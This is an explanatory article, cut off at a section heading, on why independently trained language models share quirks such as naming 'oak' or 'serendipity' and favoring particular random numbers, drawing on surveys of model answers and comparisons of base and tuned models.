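# Shared unexplained behavioral quirks across independently trained language models

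## What a shared quirk is and how separately built models could come to have one

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Rival companies build these models, mostly in secret, yet the models often give the same answer to a question that has hundreds of good ones. If you start a fresh conversation with chatbots from two or three companies and type "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." in each, the answer will very probably be oak. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put that request to 105 models from more than twenty laboratories, eight times each, and oak made up 95% of the answers. When told to "Pick a word", models most often choose "serendipity". *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) documents that models asked for a story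 with little direction repeatedly write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias.

### Quirks, families and independence

A quirk is a recurring habit of a model that its task does not call for and that its developers did not knowingly aim for. If every chatbot names Paris as the capital of France, the task explains it. Emily Wenger, who studies model similarity at Duke University, told the journalist Kayser-Bril (2025) in *Are all LLMs the same?* that people expect models to resemble one another in grammar and facts. If every chatbot declines to help with a nerve agent, the developers intended that. A shared preference for oak would count as a quirk, since presumably no developer wanted it. Outsiders can't easily tell what developers intended because companies rarely publish everything they trained for, so a few habits that look like quirks may turn out to be deliberate.

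A model family is the set of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen. A quirk is shared when it appears in several families. Many habits are confined to one family. Scientific American describes tools built on different models as having different idiolects, the term linguists use for one person's way of speaking, and Parikh found that models in the same family agree on particular rare answers more often than their general leanings would predict. Agreement across families can also be limited. In a 2025 forum post, *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all told the same joke, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. When each model told five more jokes, the only overlap was between Claude and Gemini.

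Two models are independently trained if different developers trained them from separate starting weights, which are the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, that training adjusts. If two such models share a habit, the reason can't be that they are the same network under two names, but almost any other explanation remains possible.

Separately built models may share quirks partly because their training data overlap. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers use internet scrapes because they are rich and cheap, and that the scraped datasets of large models often partly overlap. Training fits a network to the patterns in its data, so two nearly identical datasets should lead two networks to similar solutions. According to Kayser-Bril, Wenger's laboratory has found that models grow more alike as their training data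 overlap more.

Developers also reuse one another's published material for the later stages of training. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes a set of example conversations built mainly from selected datasets in the chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron family. Developers hire the same people, too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the main customers of Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors and writers to judge models' answers, according to the Chinese-language article *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). Mercor now wants more clients among Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Models also learn from other models' text, either because it has spread over the web or through distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs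 or probabilities.

### How a model arrives at a word

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is:

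$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the draw follows the model's own probabilities. As $T$ approaches zero, the model picks the top-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, but they do little against a strong habit. If a model is choosing between only two tokens and favors one 99 to 1, a temperature of 1.4 lowers the odds to about 27 to 1, so the favorite still appears 96% of the time. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reports a similar result for text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI instruction-following model that gave nearly the same reply every time to the question "Are bugs real?" A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text became incoherent, because the higher temperature makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely along with the reasonable alternatives.

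Researchers also can't fully rely on temperature as an experimental control. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, only 58 of the 105 model services applied the setting. Answers from the other 47, including all the Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models since GPT-5, varied as before.

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's answers on a few options when many would do, and the modal answer is the most common one in a set. Mode collapse alone does not produce a shared quirk, because models can collapse onto different answers. If one model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ and another with probability $q_i$, the chance that they agree on a given try is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. Two models agree at least 81% of the time if they each put 90% on the same word, but at most 18% of the time if they each put 90% on different words. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions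 They Can Describe* (2026) reports that five model families asked for a number from 1 to 100 each favored a different one (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). The habit they share is having a favorite. An explanation of "oak" therefore has to cover both why each model narrows its answers and why they all narrow to the same tree.

Researchers often measure how unexpected an answer is by its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits. An answer with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

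### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The network scores best by matching the frequencies in the text. If "heads" follows a certain kind of passage half the time, the best prediction gives it a probability of one half. This produces a base model, which continues documents and is not yet an assistant, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

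Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the standard objective. For $N$ requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$, training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\left[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_N \mid x_N)\right]$$

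Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the data are far narrower, and a request with many good answers may appear with only one of them. The examples can still cover many kinds of task. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's models, lists mathematics, coding, tool use, conversation, creative writing, role-play and safety.

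Preference tuning comes next in many training processes. People or other models compare answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then train the assistant to get higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly to favor the preferred answer in each pair. Many developers add further reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic or code that must pass tests.

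A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in this sequence. Open projects such as OLMo and Tülu, both from the Allen Institute for AI, publish one after each stage, so outsiders can see when a habit first appears. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, so researchers draw conclusions about those by analogy with the open ones.

### Early sightings and early guesses

The post on mode collapse also shows the risk of guessing causes from outputs, because its observations held up but its explanation was wrong. Its author, who writes as Janus, compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the base model. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model heavily favored 97. Conjecture published the comparison under a title that attributed the collapse to RLHF. Janus had given the same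 explanation for the model's odd behavior to dozens of people over several months, and none of them had objected. It later emerged that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on that model. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explained that OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, and reported more collapse in it than in models trained with RLHF.

A 2024 test, *LLMs have favorites numbers*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored 47 and Claude 3 Haiku favored 42. It raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained Claude on GPT-3.5, which had favored 42 in someone else's test six months earlier. This is a guess based on one coincidence, and people like 42 too. In November 2025, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, HammyMcBurgers (2025), asked in *Why do all text LLMs, no matter how censored they are* why every company's models had the same quirks and the same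 stock names. Commenters suggested that the causes were shared web crawls, similar RLHF, low temperatures, tokenizers and chatbot text in new training sets. One commenter disputed the premise and said the models differ in tone. The essayist Gwern Branwen keeps a long list of such papers, posts and complaints, the *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*.

Kayser-Bril, one of these observers, tried to measure the similarity by collecting about 300 lists of dates in world history from OpenAI, xAI and Google models. Two lists from ChatGPT shared 18 events in 100 on average, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. The overlap was therefore only a little smaller between companies, but without lists written by people for comparison, it is unclear whether 14 is a lot.

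### The candidate causes and what each predicts

If pretraining text is the cause, base models should show the habit before any post-training. Models do not simply repeat the most common word, however. Parikh found that the models' top answer was also the most common word in text, among all the answers they gave, in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers to "Name a vegetable." Text could still favor "carrot" where someone names a typical vegetable, and word counts would not show that.

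If post-training causes a quirk, the quirk should appear or sharpen at an identifiable stage. One way post-training could cause a quirk is through accidental patterns in the data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data in separate chunks, each meant to teach one behavior, and that models learn incidental patterns in these chunks that developers overlook. They traced odd behavior, such as rejecting true facts presented in a certain question format, to specific chunks. Models from different companies would share a quirk this way only if the companies' chunks contained the same accidental pattern, which is more likely when they use the same public datasets or the same contractors.

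These two causes are hard to separate because a later stage of training can bring out something the base model already had. *Represented but misread* (2026) discusses the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use. Other work has qualified the hypothesis by showing that gains from post-training keep growing with more data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) gives two possible explanations for answers that look alike right after instruction tuning. The tuning may create the sameness, or it may unlock a sameness latent in the base model. To tell these apart, researchers can check how the base model ranks the candidate answers, even ones it rarely produces. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) adds an intermediate explanation, in which a base model's probabilities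 vary widely with the words that precede the request, and instruction tuning settles on one of those many distributions. If so, the habit exists before tuning, but only in some contexts, and it is still unclear why different companies' training would settle on the same distribution.

If a habit spread by copying, it should appear first in the teacher model and later in the models trained on its text. Model families with no exposure to that text should lack the habit. The habit should also include details too arbitrary for two developers to reach separately. A commenter on the atoms joke gave the example of models from other companies that introduce themselves as trained by OpenAI.

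If the habit comes from architecture, meaning the design of the network and of the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, then changing the design while keeping the data fixed should change the habit. One Lemmy reply suggested that a common name such as Jennifer fits in one token while rarer names need several, which might tilt models toward common names. Settling this requires training models with different designs on the same data, because existing model families differ in both.

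A habit can also come from the way a company runs a finished model. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Parikh switched this off in the 25 models that allowed it, and their answers became less conventional. Their average surprisal, measured against the other models' answers, rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. Some of the sameness that users see therefore depends on whether reasoning is switched on.

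### The possibility that people do it too

These causes are needed only if we can reject the null hypothesis that people share the habit and models merely imitate them. Taken strictly, that hypothesis predicts that models give each answer about as often as people do, but they don't when naming trees. In published norms, 31% of American undergraduates named oak first, while 95% of model answers were oak. The students were listing as many trees as they could, so Parikh treats the comparison as a reference point rather than a matched experiment, but the gap is very wide. The newsletter *Catch-up service* reports a similar gap for random numbers, with people choosing 7 about 28% of the time and models about 90%. Models' longer answers also vary less than people's. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to models and people and found much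 less variety across the models. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories from ten models resembled one another more than human stories from a writing forum did.

So imitation may explain why the models' favorite is oak or 7, but something else must explain why they choose it almost every time. Imitation doesn't explain every favorite, either. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students chose their own, the United States, but the models chose it in only two of 820 answers.

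GPT-5, Claude and other models wrongly answer that a seahorse emoji exists, and many people believe it too. The researcher Theia Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that the models may have learned the error from human writing, or that models and people may both have inferred it because so many other sea animals have an emoji. Removing every mention of the emoji from the training text should eliminate the error if the models learned it from human writing, but not if they inferred it.

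## How often different models give the same one-word answer

To count how often models agree, a researcher has to decide when two answers are the same. For one-word answers, a program can check whether the words match. Longer answers are harder to compare, because two sentences can express the same idea in different words, or differ in meaning despite sharing most of their words. The best-known study of agreement between models used longer answers, and its critics argue that its method overstated the agreement.

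### Agreement between longer answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and put them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are is their cosine similarity:

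$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers seemed to form two groups on a plot, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

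These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note that this only shows the measure's scale and is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any sensible writer would score above that range. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, all of which raise the score even if the ideas differ.

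They proposed a harder comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They built these pairs from the original study's data in two ways. In the first, software grouped the answers by embedding, and the researchers paired answers from different groups. In the second, Claude Fable 5 read each answer and labeled its main idea. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Jiang and colleagues had treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 32% of the different-idea pairs scored that high with the first method and 20% with the second.

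Some of the effect remains. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for different-idea pairs under the first method and 3.1 times under the second. But the 61.2% measures how often single models repeat themselves, so it is better evidence of mode collapse than of agreement between different companies' models.

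The metaphors give more direct evidence of agreement between companies. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models and had Claude Fable 5 label them. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study's models. A weaver appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%. The description of two groups, rivers and weavers, was therefore wrong, but the models agreed on one idea even more than it implied. Time was also a favorable example for finding agreement, since its metaphors were among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

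Some requests leave more room for different answers than others. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) asked nine models for ranked lists of answers to the same 100 requests and found more agreement than chance would produce on 93 of them. Agreement averaged 6.5 times the chance level on the 24 narrowest requests, which included paraphrasing a given text, and 1.1 times on the 13 broadest. Their measure of breadth partly depends on how much the models agreed, so some of this difference comes from the measure itself. The request for a metaphor about time ranked among the broadest, which suggests that models with the same first answer can differ further down their lists.

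None of this shows that models agree more than people do. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the responses, so they did not use them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people using OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote. The researchers chose 390 requests in 13 languages, most with about three human replies, and gave them to 23 models from five families. Replies from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for replies from two different people. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were, and the other eight all included one of two very small models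 that wrote incoherently outside English. The models' replies were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. Cutting replies to 500 characters barely changed how much each model repeated itself, but the researchers did not rerun the comparison between models with the shortened replies. Models seem to agree more than people do on longer answers, by a modest margin on this scale.

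### How the One-Word Census works

Parikh's One-Word Census uses answers short enough to match exactly, so it doesn't need embeddings. Of its 96 requests, 95 name a category, such as cheeses, tools or vices, and the other is "Pick a word." Each ends with "Reply with one word only." Each of the 105 models received every request in a new conversation, with no other instructions, and answered it eight times at a requested temperature of 1.0. A program removed capitals and punctuation, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted identical words. A few models had left the service before the list grew from 31 requests to 96, so the total was 78,348 valid answers.

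The Census measures how unusual a model's answers are by their surprisal among the other models' answers. Parikh leaves out the model's own answers, because otherwise a model could make a strange word look common by repeating it. For an answer $a$, the formula is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $n(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers in the category, including any that only the scored model gave. Adding 1 to every count (add-one smoothing) prevents a word that no other model gave from having a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal.

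In an invented example, the 104 other models answer "Name a tree" 832 times. They give 12 distinct answers, and 790 of the 832 are "oak". "Oak" then has a smoothed probability of 791/844, or about 94%, and a surprisal of about 0.09 bits. If a model says "larch" and no other model has, the number of distinct answers rises to 13, so "larch" has a probability of 1/845 and a surprisal of about 9.7 bits. A model that says "oak" seven times and "larch" once averages about 1.3 bits for trees, nearly all of it from "larch".

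A model's overall score is its average surprisal across all its valid answers. Each additional bit means its answers are typically half as likely among the other models. The score depends on which models are in the comparison, so a large family, such as the panel's 16 GPT models, could make its own habits look normal. To check for this, Parikh rescored every model with its relatives removed from the comparison, and the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.993, where 1 means the same order).

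### The shared favorites and runners-up

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers. "Sahara" made up 99% of answers for deserts, "quartz" 98% for minerals, "oak" 95% for trees, and "hammer" 95% for tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. Two tree answers drawn at random would both be "oak" about 90% of the time. In a category with the median share of 58%, two random answers would both be the most common one about a third of the time. Agreement was weakest in categories where no example stands out, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23%.

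Some of these results are unremarkable, because the Sahara and Mount Everest are the most famous desert and mountain. The agreement on "serendipity" is harder to explain, because the models could pick any English word. It made up 372 of 816 answers, or 46%, followed by "apple" with 44 and "ephemeral" with 30. The models gave only 122 distinct words.

Models from major laboratories gave slightly more uniform answers than the rest. "Serendipity" made up 49% of the answers from the 87 major-laboratory models, compared with 28% from the 18 small, community-tuned and search-based models. The two groups still had the same most common answer in 82 of the 96 categories.

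The models also tend to share a second choice. When they named an inventor other than Edison, 95% of the answers were "Tesla". "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, "broccoli" 83% of the vegetables other than carrots, and "mango" 77% of the fruits other than apples. Any explanation of these habits therefore has to account for the shared second choices as well as the most famous example in each category.

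When asked for something less obvious, models mostly just agree on a different answer. In an earlier version of the Census with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, three times as many as the plain request, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors, telling models to think of the one most language models would produce and then choose a different one. Among answers that Claude could classify, this instruction and another strong rewording each cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%.

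Word frequency has some influence on the favorites but does not explain them, as the case of "potato" and "carrot" showed. Within a category, more common words tend to get more answers, but the correlation averages only 0.30. Parikh calculated that if models drew from the same set of answers in proportion to each word's frequency, the favorite would take 12% of the answers on average. It actually took 63%. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

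The one-word format could push models toward stock answers, so Parikh repeated the requests without it and recorded the first answer in each reply. "Oak" stayed at about 95%, and "rose" fell only from 93% to 85%. The format mattered more for people's names. The most common painter was Picasso in one-word replies, with 59%, but Vincent van Gogh in free replies, perhaps because a model can't easily give his full name in one word. Individual models' scores also changed, with a correlation of only 0.58 between the two formats. The most common answers are therefore more reliable than any model's exact rank.

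### How people answer the same requests

The human answers come from norms that Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published in 2004, which record how often American undergraduates named each example first. They cover 20 of the Census categories. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, and the students' made up 36% of theirs. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The exceptions were countries, where most students named their own, and occupations, where the two shares were almost equal.

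Models also rarely give some answers that are common among people. For example, 14% of students named "orange" as their first fruit, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Similarly, 11% of students named "tomato" as their first vegetable, but models almost never did, though this may be because tomatoes are botanically fruits.

The tasks differed because the students listed many examples and the models named only one. The wording also differed in six categories, and wording can matter a lot. When asked for "a gemstone", 30% of models said diamond and 27% said sapphire, but 88% said diamond when asked for "a precious stone", as the students were. For these six categories, Parikh used answers to the students' exact wording from the earlier panel of 44 models. The norms are also two decades old and come from students in one country, and a broader group of people would probably vary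 more.

Each model also gave eight answers and each student only one. To correct for this, Parikh gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human results available. The models' top answer took 75% of their votes, compared with 34% for the students' top answer. The two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, but 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student had given. The models mostly give answers that people also give, but their most common answer is often different, so exaggerating what people say most often can't be the whole explanation.

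### Which models conform most

Scores range from 1.00 bit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4. A typical answer from Opus 4.5 therefore has about a 50% chance of matching an answer drawn from the other models, compared with about 2.5% for Phi-4. The second-highest score is much lower, 3.68 bits for Hermes 4 70B, a community-tuned model. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% were unique to it. Some of these were good but obscure, such as pectolite for a mineral, and others were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. A high score can therefore reflect errors as well as originality.

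The country where a company is based makes little difference. Models from the leading American laboratories averaged 1.54 bits and Chinese models 1.59. Community-tuned models and those built to play characters averaged 2.50. Later training can change a model's score a lot, as two DeepSeek versions with the same base model show. Of the 105 models, 27 gave only answers that at least one other model also gave.

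A model can score high because it has an unusual favorite or because its answers vary widely. Claude Fable 5 has unusual favorites, naming gouda all eight times when asked for a cheese and mango all eight times when asked for a fruit. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, scores high because its answers vary widely. At a requested temperature of zero, its score fell from 3.04 to 0.94 bits, the lowest of any model in that test, so its preferred answers are conventional.

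The temperature test is uninformative for the 47 services that ignored the setting, so Parikh also scored only each model's most frequent answer. The ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.90, and Phi-4 and Opus 4.5 stayed at opposite ends. The Census also left reasoning, which tends to make answers more conventional, at each service's default. The scores therefore describe models as companies serve them, and part of a model's conformity may come from the service's settings rather than the model's training.

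### Whether newer models are more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), which Wenger co-wrote, tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 open-ended *Artificial Hivemind* requests and took a standard creativity test, listing original uses for ten everyday objects. The researchers sorted the models into nine groups by release date and compared only models from different providers within each group. They measured distance as 1 minus cosine similarity, so smaller numbers mean more similar answers. The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest on the creativity test, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the open-ended requests. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which model represented each family, and the trend was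 downward in every run.

The Census shows a less consistent trend. OpenAI's scores fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google's fell from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude's scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then rose part of the way back, to 1.98 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1.35 for Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's scores moved both up and down.

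The correlation between release order and score across these six lineages was −0.27, and a random ordering would produce one that strong about 4% of the time. But some later releases were small, fast models and some earlier ones were flagships. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance. The correlation was stronger without Claude, at −0.40, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the data.

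The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. Patel and colleagues gave each list of uses a single embedding, which reflects format, tone and length as well as ideas. If newer models arrange their lists in more similar ways, the distance between embeddings would shrink even if the ideas stayed just as varied. The Census doesn't measure style, and it supports the narrower conclusion that most of the major lineages have moved toward the common one-word answers and at least one has partly moved back.

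### What happens in other languages

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) summarizes a follow-up that asked models for a word in 44 languages. Models favored a particular word in each language, but it was "serendipity" only in English. The most common answer was the word for "cat" in Japanese and Polish; "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic; "sun" in Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish; and "sky" in nine languages, seven of them Indic.

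The models' favorite words have different meanings in different languages, which suggests that the favorites depend on something in each language's data rather than on one idea that the models translate. The results don't show whether the source is the pretraining text or the post-training examples. Related or neighboring languages share several favorites, such as "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic, but Japanese and Polish share "cat" although they are neither related nor neighboring.

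The language of a request can also change which picture a model chooses. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests that gave seven models the same images with instructions in Chinese, English, French or Spanish. Kimi K2.5 chose a green star in 50 of 50 tries in Chinese but 38 of 50 in English. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose it about 40 times in both languages, so the effect of language varies between models.

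For longer answers, Davey and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than people did in all 13 languages studied except Basque, where people agreed more. They also found that the better a model translated into a language, the more it repeated itself in that language compared with people. This pattern held when they excluded cases in which a model often failed to reply in the right language, which suggests that it wasn't just caused by weak models writing incoherently. Basque was the only language in the study with little text for models to learn from, so the study can't show whether models also agree less in other such languages.

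## Which numbers models pick when asked for a random one

Unlike a request to name a tree, a request for a random number has a correct distribution of answers. If the range is 1 to 10, each number should come up a tenth of the time, so researchers can measure how far a model strays from that.

Popular accounts suggest that models all favor the same numbers. Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude… pourquoi les IA choisissent-elles si souvent le nombre 17 ?*, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all favor 17 when picking from 1 to 30. According to Українська правда's *AI has a favorite number, and it's not 42*, which relays a story from The Register, ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 all chose 27 from the range 1 to 50. The researcher who noticed this found that six of the seven apps he or she tried chose 27, but seven apps are too few to show how general the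 habit is.

### Computing the probabilities instead of counting answers

Most researchers ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. Small preferences are hard to detect this way, because a number with a probability of 1 in 30 can easily turn up anywhere from once to six times in 100 tries. The software that draws the tokens can also change the result. Many services discard unlikely tokens before each draw, for example by keeping only the top candidates that together hold 95% of the probability (top-p or nucleus sampling). If a model keeps answering 17, researchers can't tell from the counts whether the model itself gives 17 such a high probability or the software removed the alternatives.

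Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided both problems by computing the probability of every integer directly from the model:

$$P(n) = \sum_{s \in S(n)} P(\text{stop} \mid x, s) \prod_{k} P(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

$x$ is the prompt, and $S(n)$ is the set of ways to spell the number $n$ in tokens. Ansari scored two spellings of each number, with and without a leading space, because most tokenizers treat these as different tokens. For each spelling $s$, the product is over the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The factor in front is the probability that the model stops after $s$.

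The probability of a number must include the chance that the model stops after writing it. Otherwise, if a model writes 17 as two tokens, 1 and then 7, the probability of 1 would include the probability of 17. Suppose a model starts with 1 half the time. After the 1, it stops in a tenth of cases and otherwise adds a 7 and then stops. The probability of the answer 1 is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, and the probability of 17 is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Without the chance of stopping, the answer 1 would get a probability of 0.5.

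The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, because a model may open with a word such as "Sure". Ansari divided each by the total to get the distribution among valid answers, and left out cases in which the total was below 0.10. The method misses numbers split into tokens in unusual ways, such as a 1 followed by a 7 in a tokenizer that has a single token for 17. Ansari checked the method on only one small Qwen model, by drawing 5,000 answers from it. The model's most common number made up 58.7% of the valid answers, close to the computed 57.9%.

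To summarize how uneven a distribution is, Ansari used its total variation distance from the uniform distribution, in which all $N$ numbers are equally likely:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n) - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

This is the share of the probability that you would have to move to make every number equally likely. Suppose a model choosing from 1 to 10 puts 80% on 7 and spreads the other 20% evenly. The 7 has 70 percentage points too many, and the others together have 70 too few. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.7. It is 0 for a fair draw and at most $1 - 1/N$ for $N$ numbers, which is 0.9 for ten.

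### What changes between base and tuned models

Ansari tested 18 lines of open-weight models from seven developers. Each model chose from ranges that began at 1 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. In 15 of the lines, both the base model and the tuned model gave usable answers. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples before the request, and gave the tuned models the request alone with the reply already begun as "Answer:", so that both had to give a number next. Ansari attributes the differences between base and tuned models to instruction tuning, but several of the tuned models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, also went through preference tuning, so the comparison covers post-training as a whole.

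In all 15 pairs, the tuned model was further from uniform than its base model. For the range 1 to 30, the distance from uniform for Google's gemma-3-4b rose from 0.135 to 0.966, out of a possible 0.967. The tuned version puts 99.96% of its probability on 17, while the base version gave 17 slightly less than a fair share. The smallest change was in Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B, which went from 0.145 to 0.260. Some base models were nearly uniform. The OLMo-2-7B base model had a distance of 0.063 and gave its most likely number a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% in a fair draw.

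Eight of the 15 pairs are Qwen models, so the 15 results aren't independent confirmations, but the other seven come from four developers and all moved the same way. The software that draws a number from the model's probabilities explains little of the unevenness. At a temperature of 1, keeping only the top 95% of the probability typically added 0.035 to the distance and never more than 0.082. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) had already found by sampling that base models are closer to uniform, and Ansari's calculations confirm this without sampling error.

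The tuned models also avoid the same numbers. Base models picked 1 and the top of the range about 30% to 60% as often as an average number in between. The typical tuned model picked them less than a thousandth as often. Tuning therefore strengthened a tendency the base models already had.

Avoidance of round numbers, by contrast, appeared only after tuning. In the range 1 to 100, excluding the endpoint 100, the typical base model picked multiples of 10 at about 92% of their fair share, while the typical tuned model almost never picked them. The other multiples of 5, such as 15 and 35, fell from 110% of their fair share to 16%. The same pattern appears in the shorter ranges, but it rests on very few numbers there, since 10 is the only multiple of 10 between the endpoints of 1 to 20. The avoidance is also not absolute, as three of the 15 tuned models favored 15 in the range 1 to 30.

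A preference for odd numbers is harder to establish. A model can seem to prefer them just because it avoids multiples of 10 or nearly always picks 17. Ansari therefore removed the multiples of 5, the endpoints and each model's favorite before comparing odd numbers with even ones. In the range 1 to 100, tuned models typically gave odd numbers 2.09 times as much probability as even ones, and 27 of 33 results favored odd numbers. The 33 results come from 17 tuned models, nearly all of which Ansari tested both with and without the opening "Answer:". For base models, the ratio was only 1.16. In the ranges up to 20 and 30, a third of the tuned results favored even numbers. Even in the largest range, removing each model's top three numbers cut the typical ratio to 1.20, so much of the preference came from a few popular odd numbers.

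### Whether models share a favorite

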